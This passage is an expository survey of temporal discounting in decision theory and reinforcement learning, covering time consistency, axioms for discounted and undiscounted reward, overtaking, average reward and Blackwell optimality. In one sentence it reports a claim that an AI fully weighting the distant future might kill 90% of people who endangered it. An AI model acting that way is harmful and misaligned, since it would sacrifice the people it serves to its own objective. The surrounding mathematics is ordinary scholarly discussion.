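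Such a solution always exists in the settings Lattimore and Hutter study, but there may be more than one. The agent with the two-step window could plan to cash in at any odd-numbered step or at any even-numbered step, and no single self has a reason to deviate from either plan. Lattimore and Hutter see the lack of a unique answer as another reason to use consistent weights.

### How exponential discounting became a standard of rationality

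The economists who introduced exponential discounting did not recommend it. Frank Ramsey (1928) attributed the preference for earlier pleasures to a weak imagination, and Paul Samuelson (1937) called several assumptions of his own model arbitrary. Samuelson also wrote that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed". Callender argues that the model gained its authority from Strotz's theorem, because other economists came to think that inconsistent agents could be exploited.

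Suppose the hyperbolic agent above owns a claim to 10 units on day 10. On day 0 it values 15 units on day 11 at 0.34 more than its claim, so it will pay a trader a small fee to swap. On day 10 it values the original 10 units at 2.5 more than the 15, so it pays another fee to swap back. It ends up with its original claim, having paid two fees.

This argument works only if the agent is naive and the trader is well informed. An agent that foresees the second swap, as the first self does in Lattimore and Hutter's game, has no reason to pay for the first swap. Callender adds that the trader must know when the agent will change its mind and at what prices, and that people seldom meet such traders. A non-exponential agent may also resemble an exponential one for as long as anyone can observe it. If one agent uses weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and another uses 1, 0.5 and 0.24, only a carefully chosen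 offer can reveal the difference. A consistent agent can also ruin itself. Callender describes a steep exponential discounter who spends a fortune in one weekend, as planned, and regrets it on Monday.

### Stationarity, consistency and invariance

Economists also derived exponential discounting from axioms, which are conditions on an agent's preferences. According to Pitis, Tjalling Koopmans gave the first such derivation for a discounted sum in 1960. Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein published a well-known version in 1982, for choices between single rewards on given dates. Four of their five axioms are common ones that yield a utility function, and the fifth, stationarity, gives the exponential form.

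Stationarity is easy to confuse with time consistency. Callender, using definitions from the economist Yoram Halevy, separates both from a third condition, invariance. Suppose someone answers these questions:

| Question | When asked | Smaller reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | today | $100 today | $120 in a week |
| Q2 | today | $100 in a year | $120 in a year and a week |
| Q3 | a year from today | $100 that day | $120 a week later |

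A person with stationary preferences answers Q1 and Q2 the same way. A person with consistent preferences answers Q2 and Q3 the same way, since both concern the same rewards on the same dates. A person with invariant preferences answers Q1 and Q3 the same way, since both involve the same delays but are asked on different dates. If any two of these conditions hold, so does the third.

Someone who chooses $100 in Q1 and $120 in Q2 violates stationarity but hasn't reversed any preference, because she gave both answers on the same day. If she then chooses $100 in Q3, she is inconsistent, whereas if she chooses $120, she has kept to her plan and violated invariance instead. Most discounting experiments include only the first two questions, so they can't distinguish these cases.

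Three agents show that none of the conditions implies another. The hyperbolic agent satisfies only invariance. The agent that counts all rewards equally up to day 10 satisfies only consistency, because it prefers 15 on day 6 to 10 on day 5, but 10 on day 10 to 15 on day 11. An agent whose discount factor falls from 0.7 on day 0 to 0.6 on day 10 satisfies only stationarity. It discounts exponentially on both days, yet on day 0 it plans to wait for the 15, and on day 10 it takes the 10 instead. Exponential discounting at each moment therefore guarantees consistency only if the discount factor also stays the same.

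Stationarity has little appeal in its own right. It requires someone who prefers the sequence "fish, vegetables, fish" to "vegetables, fish, vegetables" to keep that preference when the same meal is added to the start of both. Callender's counterexample is a diner who never wants fish twice in a row. If the added meal is fish, this diner may well reverse the preference without being irrational.

### Does temporal neutrality require exponential discounting?

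In *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, Callender (2023) tries to give stationarity a better foundation. Temporal neutrality is the view that the timing of a good or harm does not matter in itself, although it can matter indirectly, for example because later events are less certain. Callender counts Adam Smith, Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls among its defenders.

He distinguishes an event's position relative to the present, which changes as time passes, from its calendar date, which stays fixed. If position relative to the present should not matter, a person's ranking of dated rewards should stay the same as the present moves forward. This property is called consistency. If the calendar date should not matter, the ranking should stay the same when the rewards and the moment of choice shift together to another date, which is called invariance. Consistency and invariance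 together imply stationarity, and with Fishburn and Rubinstein's other axioms they imply exponential discounting.

The deduction is valid, but the neutrality in its premises is weaker than the kind philosophers have usually defended. Someone with a discount factor of 0.5 a year counts a pain next year half as much as the same pain now, yet she satisfies both premises because she compares any two dates the same way from every earlier date. Sidgwick held that next year's feelings should matter as much as the next minute's if they are equally certain, which requires a discount rate of zero. Callender accepts that his argument permits a zero rate without requiring it. He offers a stricter condition to force a zero rate, but it compares outcomes only when they share a date, so every exponential discounter satisfies it. His argument therefore supports a particular form of discounting for people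 who discount, but gives them no reason to discount.

Callender himself doubts both premises. Consistency looks unreasonable when tastes change. He no longer prefers chocolate ice cream to coffee, and he sees no reason to defer to his earlier preference. Restricting the premise to people with stable preferences would make the standard cover fewer choices. New information causes a similar problem, since a sensible person revises a plan after an unexpected loss of income.

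Invariance is even less plausible at first sight, because dates often matter. In an example from Strotz, someone who orders champagne for a birthday wants it on that day and not a week later. A defender can reply that invariance applies only to pure time preference, the preference that remains after removing every other reason to care about a date. Callender doubts that anyone can clearly distinguish pure time preference from those other reasons. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, his example is ageing, which gives people reasons to discount that are hard to separate from the passage of time itself, and he concludes that non-exponential discounting is often rational.

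He is more sympathetic to a reply by the philosopher Katie Steele, who would count preferences about calendar dates as part of an outcome's utility. Champagne on a birthday is then a better outcome than champagne a week later, and discounting reflects only distance from the present. This preserves invariance, but if a modeller may always explain sensitivity to dates by adjusting utilities, no observed choice can count against the premise.

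### What expected-utility theory leaves open

Choices between single dated rewards don't determine the discount factor. Suppose one agent has a discount factor of 0.7 and assigns utilities of 10 and 15 to two rewards. Another has a factor of 0.49 and assigns them utilities of 100 and 225. The second agent's discounted utilities are the squares of the first's, so both agents rank the two rewards the same way, whatever their dates.

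The two can choose differently between the smaller reward for certain and a 50% chance of the larger. The first compares 10 with 7.5 and takes the certain reward, while the second compares 100 with 112.5 and gambles.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard axioms for choices between gambles, or lotteries. There are four:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
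- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: the agent ranks A and B in the same way when each is mixed, in equal proportion, with the same third lottery C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent satisfies all four conditions if and only if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, so squaring the utilities, as above, would generally change the agent's choices.

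Expected-utility theory alone does not imply a discounted sum. An outcome can be an entire history, in which case the theorem assigns a number to each history without restricting how that number depends on the individual steps. Suppose someone judges a holiday by its best day and maximises the expected quality of that day. She satisfies all four axioms. After a day worth 8, she doesn't care whether the next is worth 5 or 3, although she would prefer the 5 if it were the only day. A discounted sum that assigns a reward to each day can represent her indifference only by giving the second day no weight. But then a 3 followed by an 8 would be worth 3, when she values it at 8.

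A modeller can still describe her preferences with step-by-step rewards by making each reward equal to the improvement in the best day so far. An 8 followed by a 5 then gives rewards of 8 and 0. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that rewards of this kind generally depend on the whole history. Rewards that depend only on the latest step require a further axiom.

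### From memoryless preferences to a discount factor

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add an axiom they call memorylessness, which requires the agent to rank two possible futures the same way regardless of how it reached the current state. The holiday-maker violates it because, after a day worth 8, she no longer has a preference between a day worth 5 and one worth 3.

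They show that memoryless preferences have a simple form. Let t be a transition, meaning one step from a state to the next, let h be the history that follows it, and write t·h for the two together. Then

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) · u(h)

where r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier. To see why, consider how the agent ranks lotteries over futures before t and after it. By memorylessness, the rankings are the same. Two expected-utility functions that give the same ranking can differ only in their zero point and unit, so one must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. The constant is r(t) and the multiple is m(t).

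The multiplier resembles a discount factor, but it can vary between transitions and can exceed 1. Suppose one first step gives a reward of 5 with a multiplier of 0.1, and another gives 4 with a multiplier of 1. If the best available future is worth 10, the first option totals 6 and the second totals 14. The agent therefore prefers the history that starts with the second step, even though it prefers the first step on its own. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to make every multiplier equal to 1 and so obtain a plain sum.

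Bowling and colleagues approach the same question from the "reward hypothesis" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton proposed that one can understand all goals and purposes as the maximisation of an expected sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues ask what an agent's preferences must be like for this to hold with rewards that depend only on the latest transition. They add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to the original four. For every transition t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two lotteries A and B over histories, the agent is indifferent between these mixtures:

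- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

Putting t first shrinks the difference in utility between A and B by the factor γ(t). Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, t gives a reward of 1, and γ(t) is 0.5. Then t·A is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and t·B is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the difference falls from 6 to 3. A mixture of t·A with probability ⅔ and B with probability ⅓ is worth ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 4 = 5⅓. A mixture of t·B with probability ⅔ and A with probability ⅓ is worth the same, ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 10 = 5⅓. If γ(t) is 1, both probabilities become ½, and the agent doesn't care which of the two histories t delays.

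Their Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some expected-utility function has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The main step of the proof sets the utility of the empty history to 0 and takes B in the axiom to be the empty history. Equating the utilities of the two mixtures and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) then gives u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). Defining r(t) as u(t), the utility of t on its own, gives the formula u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

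The result is close to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's. Bowling and colleagues show that if γ(t) may exceed 1, their axiom becomes equivalent to memorylessness. Strictly, this holds only when γ(t) is positive, because a factor of 0 makes the agent indifferent between all futures after t. The table shows how each assumption restricts the utility of a history t·h.

| Assumptions about preferences | Utility of t·h |
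|---|---|
| The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms | any number |
| The four axioms and memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| The four axioms and temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| As above, with the same γ below 1 for every transition | r(t) + γu(h), a discounted sum |
| The four axioms and additivity | r(t) + u(h), a plain sum |

Some reasonable-looking goals satisfy none of the last four rows. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that wants a high total but dislikes variance. It first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If its penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, it does best to choose the opposite of its first reward so that the total is always 1, which requires it to remember that reward.

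Bowling and colleagues blame the fifth axiom here and suggest adding the missing information to the state. That would let the agent carry out its policy, but its preferences also violate independence. With a penalty of 3, it prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1. If each is mixed half and half with a certain 1, the preference reverses, because the first becomes an even chance of 1 or 2, worth 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, while the second is still worth 1. No amount of memory in the state can make expected utility represent these preferences.

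### Preferences that fit no fixed discount factor

A constant γ is a further restriction on top of memorylessness, and an example from Pitis shows how much it can exclude. An agent walks along a cliff for ever on a high, a middle or a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Its designer assigns these utilities:

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path for ever | 100 |
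| Stay on the middle path for ever | 0 |
| Stay on the high path for ever | 50 |
| From the middle, jump to the low path at once | 80 |
| From the middle, walk one step, then jump | 70 |
| From the high path, jump to the middle and then to the low path at once | 70 |
| From the high path, walk one step, then make both jumps | 60 |

Nothing here looks irrational. The low path is best, delay in reaching it is bad, and someone who will never reach it should stay on the high path.

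Suppose the agent has a fixed discount factor γ and a fixed reward for each kind of move. On the middle path, walking one step before jumping is worth 70 and jumping at once is worth 80, so each step must give a reward of 70 − 80γ. Similarly, each step on the high path must give 60 − 70γ. The middle reward is larger by 10(1 − γ). Over an endless walk, the difference adds up to 10(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) = 10, so staying on the middle path is 10 units better than staying on the high path, whatever γ is. The designer wanted it to be 50 units worse. With γ = 0.9, for example, staying on the middle path forever is worth −20 and staying on the high path forever is worth −30.

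Pitis's remedy is to let the discount factor depend on the state and the action. These rewards and factors reproduce all seven utilities:

| Move | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Walk on the low path | 10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Walk on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Walk on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |

Staying high for ever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and walking one high step before making both jumps is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. As the agent puts off its jump from the high path step by step, the value of the plan falls from 70 to 60, then 55, then 52.5, and approaches 50.

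One could also keep a fixed factor of 0.9 and let rewards depend on earlier moves. One would then multiply each reward by the discount factors of all the moves so far and divide it by 0.9 once for each of those moves. The example therefore rules out only the combination of a fixed factor and rewards that ignore the past.

The agent remains consistent when the factor varies in this way, even though its weights are not exponential. The weight of a later reward depends on the moves that lead to it, not on when the agent evaluates the plan. After each move, the agent divides all the remaining weights on its path by the same number, so they stay in proportion, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires. Strotz's theorem does not apply because it covers only weights that depend on delay alone.

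Pitis derives this form from seven axioms, four of which are close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The other three require the agent to ignore differences between policies that could never affect what happens, to rank plans the same way just before and just after an action, and to give vanishing importance to the distant future. He also assumes that the agent's preferences don't depend on the past. These assumptions don't require the discount factor to be constant, or even to stay below 1 at every step.

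Earlier theorists had ruled out factors above 1 because repeating such a step for ever could give a history unlimited utility. Pitis replies that an agent need not evaluate histories that cannot occur, just as a chess player need not evaluate a game in which White makes the same pawn move every turn. Suppose the high path has a factor of 1.2, but the agent slips to the middle path half the time and then jumps to the low path, which is worth 80. The value X of trying to stay high satisfies

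X = 25 + 1.2 × (½X + ½ × 80)

so X is 182.5. The total is finite because the chance of staying high at each step brings the effective multiplier down to 0.6.

A fixed discount factor may still be good enough for an agent that always acts optimally. Pitis proves that for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, there are rewards that give every state and action its correct value, provided the agent acts optimally afterwards. With γ = 0, these rewards are the values themselves, so a myopic agent has foresight built into its rewards. On the cliff, an agent with γ = 0.9 correctly jumps down to the low path as fast as it can. It makes mistakes when that plan is no longer available. If a rockfall closes the way from the middle path to the low one, the agent values staying high at −30 and jumping to the middle at −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, so it jumps. By the designer's utilities, it has exchanged a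 future worth 50 for one worth −2.

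## Theory: maximising an undiscounted sum

An agent that maximises the plain sum keeps to its plans, as an exponential discounter does, because it weights every period equally and so the relative weight of any two periods stays the same as time passes. An agent therefore does not need to discount in order to be consistent.

### The case against discounting

In his 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible, although he also worked out the discounted case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, compares discounting to racial discrimination. He objects to counting a benefit for less merely because it comes later, but not to interest rates or to allowing for the risk of catastrophe. If each year counts for 95% of the year before, sparing one person from torture today is worth the torture of 168 people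 a century from now.

Yudkowsky also applies the discount to the past. At the same rate, saving Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600 would have justified burning more than 1.2 billion people 408 years later. This example needs the extra assumption that the agent gives weight to past steps, which discounting the future does not require. Both examples also weigh some people's interests against other people's, so they have less force against an agent that trades its own later utility for utility now.

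A different argument asks what a discounter would make of a very large future. PhilGoetz, in *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, imagines a civilisation that spreads from the centre of the Milky Way at the speed of light and gets utility in proportion to the number of stars it holds. He models the galaxy as a disc 100,000 light-years across, with 100 billion stars that thin out towards the edge. After t years the civilisation holds roughly 120t² stars, if one ignores a correction that matters only later. PhilGoetz halves the weight of utility every ten years, to match investments that double in that time, so year t contributes

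120t² × 2^(−t/10)

The number of stars grows by a smaller and smaller percentage each year, while the discount takes off 6.7% every year. Each year's contribution therefore peaks around year 29 and then falls towards zero. The same happens with any power of t and any discount factor below 1, so expansion through more dimensions would not help. Only exponential growth could offset the discount, and here it would have to be at least 7.2% a year.

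The first ten years make up 3.3% of the total and later years 96.7%; PhilGoetz states these shares the wrong way round. His conclusion still holds on a longer timescale. Half of the value comes after about year 39, 1% after year 121, and about two parts in 10²⁷ after year 1,000. Expanding from the centre of the galaxy to its edge takes 50,000 years, so nearly all of the expansion adds almost nothing to the total.

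Several commenters took this as a reason to reject exponential discounting. PhilGoetz replied that it is the only consistent kind, so giving it up would be irrational. But a discount rate of zero is consistent too. His evidence for a positive rate is also weak, because it comes from the returns people demand on their investments. As one commenter pointed out, an investor might care only about something they will buy in the distant future, and still discount later payments at market rates because money received sooner can earn more by then. That investor would make the same trades in the meantime as one who cared less about later utility.

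Equal weights also have uncomfortable consequences. PhilGoetz writes that an AI that fully counted the distant future might kill 90% of the people on Earth if they endangered it during a risky period. Economists more often worry about saving. Rendall's *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness* examines the argument that people who didn't discount would have to invest nearly everything they had for the sake of vast numbers of future people.

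### Many streams, one total

Options B and C in the opening example both have infinite plain sums, although C gives a reward of 2 at every later step and B only 1. Some streams have no total, such as 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, where the running total alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) allows a total over an endless future only when no reward is negative. Every stream then has a total, though it may be infinite.

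The participant in the online argument who rejected the plain sum argued that if an ideal agent's utilities are infinite, any practical approximation to them must be infinite too, and comparing infinite quantities can't reveal the finite differences on which choices depend. His opponent thought infinity was no problem, because an agent can maximise utility over T years and let T increase without bound.

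### Letting the horizon grow

This reply can fail when an agent has an asset that grows by 10% a step. The agent can consume the asset once, at any step, and gets utility equal to the asset's size at that step. If the asset starts at 1, consuming it after t steps gives a utility of 1.1ᵗ.

With a horizon of T steps, the best plan is to wait until the last step to consume the asset. That gives about 2.6 for T = 10, 117 for T = 50 and 13,781 for T = 100. For every horizon longer than 50, the best plan therefore includes waiting at step 50, and the same is true of any other step once T is large enough. As T grows, the best plans converge on waiting at every step. An agent that follows this limiting plan never consumes the asset and gets 0, which is less than any other plan would give it.

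Discounting doesn't always stop the agent from waiting forever. Consumption after t steps is worth (1.1γ)ᵗ to a discounter, so the agent consumes at once if γ is below 1/1.1, or about 0.909. It is indifferent among all dates if γ is exactly 1/1.1, and always prefers to wait if γ is higher. A discounter with a factor of 0.95 gives most of its weight to the next 20 steps, yet it never consumes the asset, just like an agent that doesn't discount.

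The outcome also depends on how utility grows with the amount consumed. If utility is the logarithm of the amount, each step of waiting adds log 1.1 to it. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 then consumes after 19 or 20 steps, which it values equally. In this case, there is a best time to consume for any discount factor below 1, but the agent with equal weights still prefers to wait at every step.

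The economist Tjalling Koopmans called this kind of problem the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, denies that it refutes undiscounted utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the plain sum of everyone's utility. He argues that people could never get trapped in endless saving, whether they followed the view successfully or merely tried to. Never consuming can't be the right plan under this view, since every other plan yields a higher sum. But the agent still has no best plan, because whichever step it consumes at, it could have had 10% more by waiting one more step.

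### A universe with an end

Rendall thinks the real problem is that nobody can foresee the end of the world. In the online argument, the participant who wanted to let T grow made the related point that the universe will eventually run down, so the agent can ignore infinity.

A known last step solves the mathematical problem, because the sum is then finite and, with finitely many actions, some plan must be best. Programmers can therefore train a program with γ = 1 on a task that always ends. The best action may then depend on how many steps remain. In the earlier replacement problem, an owner who maximises the plain sum replaces a worn machine at every step except the last, because there is no later step in which to benefit.

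With the growing asset, the agent's payoff depends on predicting correctly when the world ends. An agent that expects the world to end after step 100 waits until step 100 to consume. If the world ends one step sooner, the agent gets nothing, although it could have had 12,528 by consuming at step 99.

Suppose the agent doesn't know when the world will end, and let p be the probability of surviving each step. The expected utility of planning to consume after t steps is then (1.1p)ᵗ, so p acts exactly as a discount factor. Waiting is worthwhile whenever the risk per step is less than 1 in 11. With a risk of 1%, the expected utility grows by 8.9% for each step of delay. The chance that anyone will be left to consume the asset is 37% after 100 steps and about 0.004% after 1,000. An agent that is certain the world will end may therefore still have no best date to stop waiting.

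If rewards are bounded, a constant risk of death makes the expected total finite. With a 1% risk per step, a reward of 1 at every step has an expected total of 100, the same as its discounted total for an immortal agent with a discount factor of 0.99. But the mortal agent would give up a lot of reward to halve its risk, because that would double its expected total to 200, while the immortal agent has no risk to reduce.

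A finite expected total also depends on the risk never disappearing. If the agent gives even a one-in-a-million probability to a future that goes on forever at a steady positive level of utility, its expected total is infinite again. Current physics may justify making that probability small, but hardly zero.

### Overtaking

The suggestion to let T grow works better as a way of comparing two given plans. Instead of finding the best plan for each horizon, the agent can check which of two plans has the higher running total, and whether it stays ahead as T increases. Economists call this the overtaking criterion. For streams u and v, let

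σ_T = (u₁ − v₁) + (u₂ − v₂) + … + (u_T − v_T)

be u's lead after T steps. Then u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of σ_T, as T grows, is at least 0. In other words, u may fall behind for a while, but eventually it must never be behind by more than any margin one cares to name. Option C's lead over option B grows by 1 at every later step, so C is better, as it should be.

Ramsey had used a similar device. He assumed that utility has a highest attainable level, which he called bliss, and minimised the total shortfall from it. Suppose bliss is 10 units per step. One plan falls short of it by 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, and another by 9, 3, 1, ⅓ and so on. Both plans have infinite total utility, but their total shortfalls are 16 and 13.5. The second plan is therefore better by 2.5 units, even though it starts worse.

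Whether a best plan exists depends on the available options. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans studied a simple model of production in which society maximises a sum of future utilities per head. He found that zero is the smallest discount rate for which an optimal path exists, so the plain sum can be maximised in his model. No optimal path exists if the rate is negative, which would give later people extra weight. According to a summary in the published discussion, people can't choose their discount rate freely when the future is open-ended, because some rates leave them without an optimal path.

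Population growth can have the same effect on the sum as a negative discount rate. If society counts every person's utility, utility per head gets more weight in later years because there are more people.

Overtaking doesn't produce a best plan for the growing asset. Consuming at step 51 overtakes consuming at step 50, step 52 overtakes step 51, and every one of these plans overtakes never consuming. In other problems, overtaking can't rank the plans at all. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, gives a small example, adapted from Denardo and Miller. An agent makes one choice, after which rewards of 2 and 0 alternate for ever whatever it does. The choice is between these streams:

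u = (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …)

v = (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …)

The second stream is the first stream, u, delayed by one step, with a reward of c at the first step. After an odd number of steps, u's total is higher by 2 − c, and after an even number it is lower by c. If c is between 0 and 2, the two streams keep alternating in which has the higher total, and the differences never shrink, so neither stream is at least as good as the other.

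One can weaken the standard and call a plan optimal if no other plan is strictly better. Jonsson notes that economists studying growth have often done this. In his example, both choices then count as optimal for any c between 0 and 2, so the standard gives the agent no basis for choosing between them. For the growing asset, even this weaker standard fails, because for every date there is a later one that is strictly better.

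### The long-run average

The most widely studied criterion for undiscounted problems is the average reward per step as the number of steps grows, rather than the total. It often leads to sensible choices, as in an example the critic of the plain sum gave in the online argument. A man plans to play the board game go for ever, gaining 1 for each win and losing 1 for each loss. Slow games take an hour and he wins 70% of them, while fast games take 20 minutes and he wins 60%. His total is infinite either way, but slow play averages 0.4 an hour and fast play 0.6, so he should play fast.

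The drawback is that what happens in a finite number of steps doesn't affect an average over an endless future. Both streams in Jonsson's example average 1, whatever c is, so an agent that maximises the average is indifferent between them even if c is a million.

Several policies can have the same long-run average reward, so researchers in reinforcement learning add a tie-breaker. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann, 2025) defines an optimal policy as one with the highest long-run average, or gain, and the highest bias among policies with that gain. The bias is the expected sum of the differences between each reward and the gain. It measures how much more or less total reward the agent expects when it starts in a given state than if it earned the average at every step.

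For the machine, the policy of always replacing has a gain of 6⅔ per step, since two-thirds of the steps begin with a new machine and each of those earns 10. The bias is about 2.2 for a new machine and −4.4 for a worn one. Starting with a new machine therefore gives a one-time advantage of 6⅔ over starting with a worn one, although the total is infinite from either state.

The gain and bias replace the ordinary value of a state because repeatedly applying the Bellman recursion without discounting (γ = 1) produces ever larger numbers. Starting from 0, the recursion gives a new machine values of 10, 17, 23.5 and 30.25, and a worn machine values of 4, 10, 17 and 23.5. The differences are 6, 7, 6.5 and 6.75, and they approach 6⅔, with the error halving at each step. The choice of action depends only on the difference. Mustafin and colleagues prove that the error in such differences shrinks geometrically,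 provided that there is a single optimal policy and that it eventually leads to the same set of recurring states from any starting state.

### Average overtaking and Blackwell optimality

Average overtaking, another way to break ties, averages the lead instead of the rewards. In Jonsson's example, u's lead alternates between 2 − c and −c, so its long-run average is 1 − c. Therefore u is better if c is below 1, v is better if c is above 1, and they tie at 1. This threshold makes sense because delaying a stream that averages 1 per step by one step should reduce the total reward by about 1.

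One can also start from discounting and let the discount factor approach 1. The discounted value of u is 2/(1 − γ²), and v is worth c plus γ times as much, so u's advantage is

2(1 − γ)/(1 − γ²) − c = 2/(1 + γ) − c

As γ approaches 1, this approaches 1 − c, the same number as before. Ranking streams by this limit is called 1-optimality. Blackwell optimality, named after the statistician David Blackwell, is slightly stricter. It requires a policy to be the best for every discount factor from some point up to 1. The two criteria differ when c is exactly 1. The limit is then 0, so the options tie under 1-optimality, but 2/(1 + γ) − 1 is positive for every γ below 1, so only choosing u is Blackwell optimal.

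| Criterion | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 | c = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | no ranking | no ranking | no ranking | v |
| Long-run average | tie | tie | tie | tie |
| Average overtaking | u | tie | v | v |
| 1-optimality | u | tie | v | v |
| Blackwell optimality | u | u | v | v |

Blackwell proved in 1962 that a decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is optimal in his sense and depends only on the current state. The difference in value between two such policies is a ratio of polynomials in γ, so it can change sign only finitely many times. Above the last sign change, one of the two is always at least as good as the other. Because there are finitely many such policies, one of them is at least as good as all the others once γ is close enough to 1. The last sign change is at γ = 0.75 in the earlier choice between 3 units now and 1 unit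 at every later step, and at γ = 0.5 in the replacement problem.

The proof doesn't apply to problems with infinitely many states. The critic of the plain sum showed why by giving the go player another option. In a week of lessons he loses 50 units and a week's play, but 1% of his remaining losses become wins. If he plays 100 fast games a week, he starts with a gain of 20 units a week, and the first week of lessons adds 0.8 to that. He loses 70 units in total by taking it, which the extra wins make up for in 88 weeks. After 100 weeks of lessons, he would need about 412 weeks to make up for the next one, but he has an endless future in which to do so. He should therefore always take another week of lessons, but if he always does, he never plays again and loses 50 units every week.

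With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, the player stops after 6 weeks of lessons. At 0.999 he stops after 176, and the number rises without limit as the factor approaches 1. No policy is best for all factors close to 1, so no Blackwell-optimal policy exists.

### Why average overtaking is hard to avoid

Averaging the lead may look like an arbitrary trick. Jonsson shows that it follows from conditions that people who don't discount would find hard to reject. He starts with five conditions on a ranking of streams:

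- Monotonicity: if one stream is never lower than another and is higher at some step, it is better.
- Anonymity: swapping the rewards at two steps leaves the stream exactly as good.
- Agreement with finite comparisons: if u beats v whenever one replaces all rewards after step n with zeros, for every n from some point on, then u is at least as good as v.
- Stationarity: putting the same first reward in front of two streams doesn't change their ranking.
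- Invariance to additions: adding the same stream to both doesn't change their ranking either.

Discounting with a factor below 1 violates only anonymity. The long-run average violates monotonicity, because a gain at a single step doesn't affect it.

Jonsson's first theorem concerns policies that choose actions based only on the current state, in a problem with finitely many states and actions. If such a policy is optimal among them under any ranking that satisfies the five conditions, it is also optimal among them under average overtaking. The converse fails for ordinary overtaking, which satisfies all five conditions but under which there may be no optimal policy even when there is one under average overtaking.

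The example with c shows how the conditions lead to the result. Write v as (c, u), meaning c followed by u, and suppose an agent considers (c, u) at least as good as u. By stationarity, it must also consider (c, c, u) at least as good as (c, u), and therefore at least as good as u. The stream u equals (2, 0, u), which differs from (c, c, u) only in the first two rewards. Anonymity and invariance to additions together imply that only the sum of those two rewards matters, so 2c must be at least 2, and c at least 1. The same argument in reverse shows that if u is at least as good as (c, u), then c is at most 1. An agent may refuse to compare the streams, but if it does compare them, its threshold for c must be 1.

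Jonsson's second theorem adds two conditions. The ranking must compare every pair of streams that these policies can generate, and it must be continuous. Continuity means, for example, that if u is at least as good as v after every positive addition to u's first reward, however small, then u is also at least as good as v without the addition. A ranking that meets all seven conditions must rank those streams as average overtaking does.

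A third theorem derives the same ranking from monotonicity, invariance to additions and a compensation principle. Under the compensation principle, which he takes from earlier work with Mark Voorneveld, a first reward equal to a stream's long-run average exactly makes up for delaying the stream by one step. This is a strong assumption because it builds in the threshold of 1 that the other conditions imply.

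### Limits on treating all times equally

Jonsson's results cover the orderly streams that arise from finite problems, and no criterion does as well for all streams. Anonymity, the equal-treatment condition, lets an agent rearrange any finite number of rewards without changing how good the stream is. If it allowed infinitely many moves, it would contradict monotonicity. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) both have infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so each is a rearrangement of the other. Anonymity would then rank them equally, but monotonicity ranks the second higher because it is better at the second step and equal everywhere else.

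Several impossibility results hold even when anonymity covers only finite swaps. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete ranking of all streams can satisfy monotonicity, anonymity and continuity, where continuity means that sufficiently small changes to the rewards never reverse a strict preference. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that monotonicity and anonymity alone rule out ranking the streams by a numerical score.

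The proof needs only streams of 0s and 1s. Suppose all the fractions between 0 and 1 are listed in some order. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that has a 1 at step n if the nth fraction is less than r, and a 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with one of its 0s changed to a 1. By monotonicity, y(r) has a higher score than x(r), so there is a gap between the two scores.

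Now take a larger number s. Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so x(s) has infinitely many 1s that x(r) lacks. By anonymity, moving the extra 1 in y(r) to one of those steps doesn't change its score, and x(s) still has more 1s. So x(s) scores higher than y(r), and the gap for s lies above the gap for r. Every real number between 0 and 1 would therefore need a separate gap. Each gap contains a fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such score exists.

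Diamond's result follows from Basu and Mitra's theorem. If a complete ranking is monotonic and continuous, then every stream of rewards between 0 and 1 is exactly as good as some constant stream. The level of that constant stream would serve as a score, which the theorem rules out.

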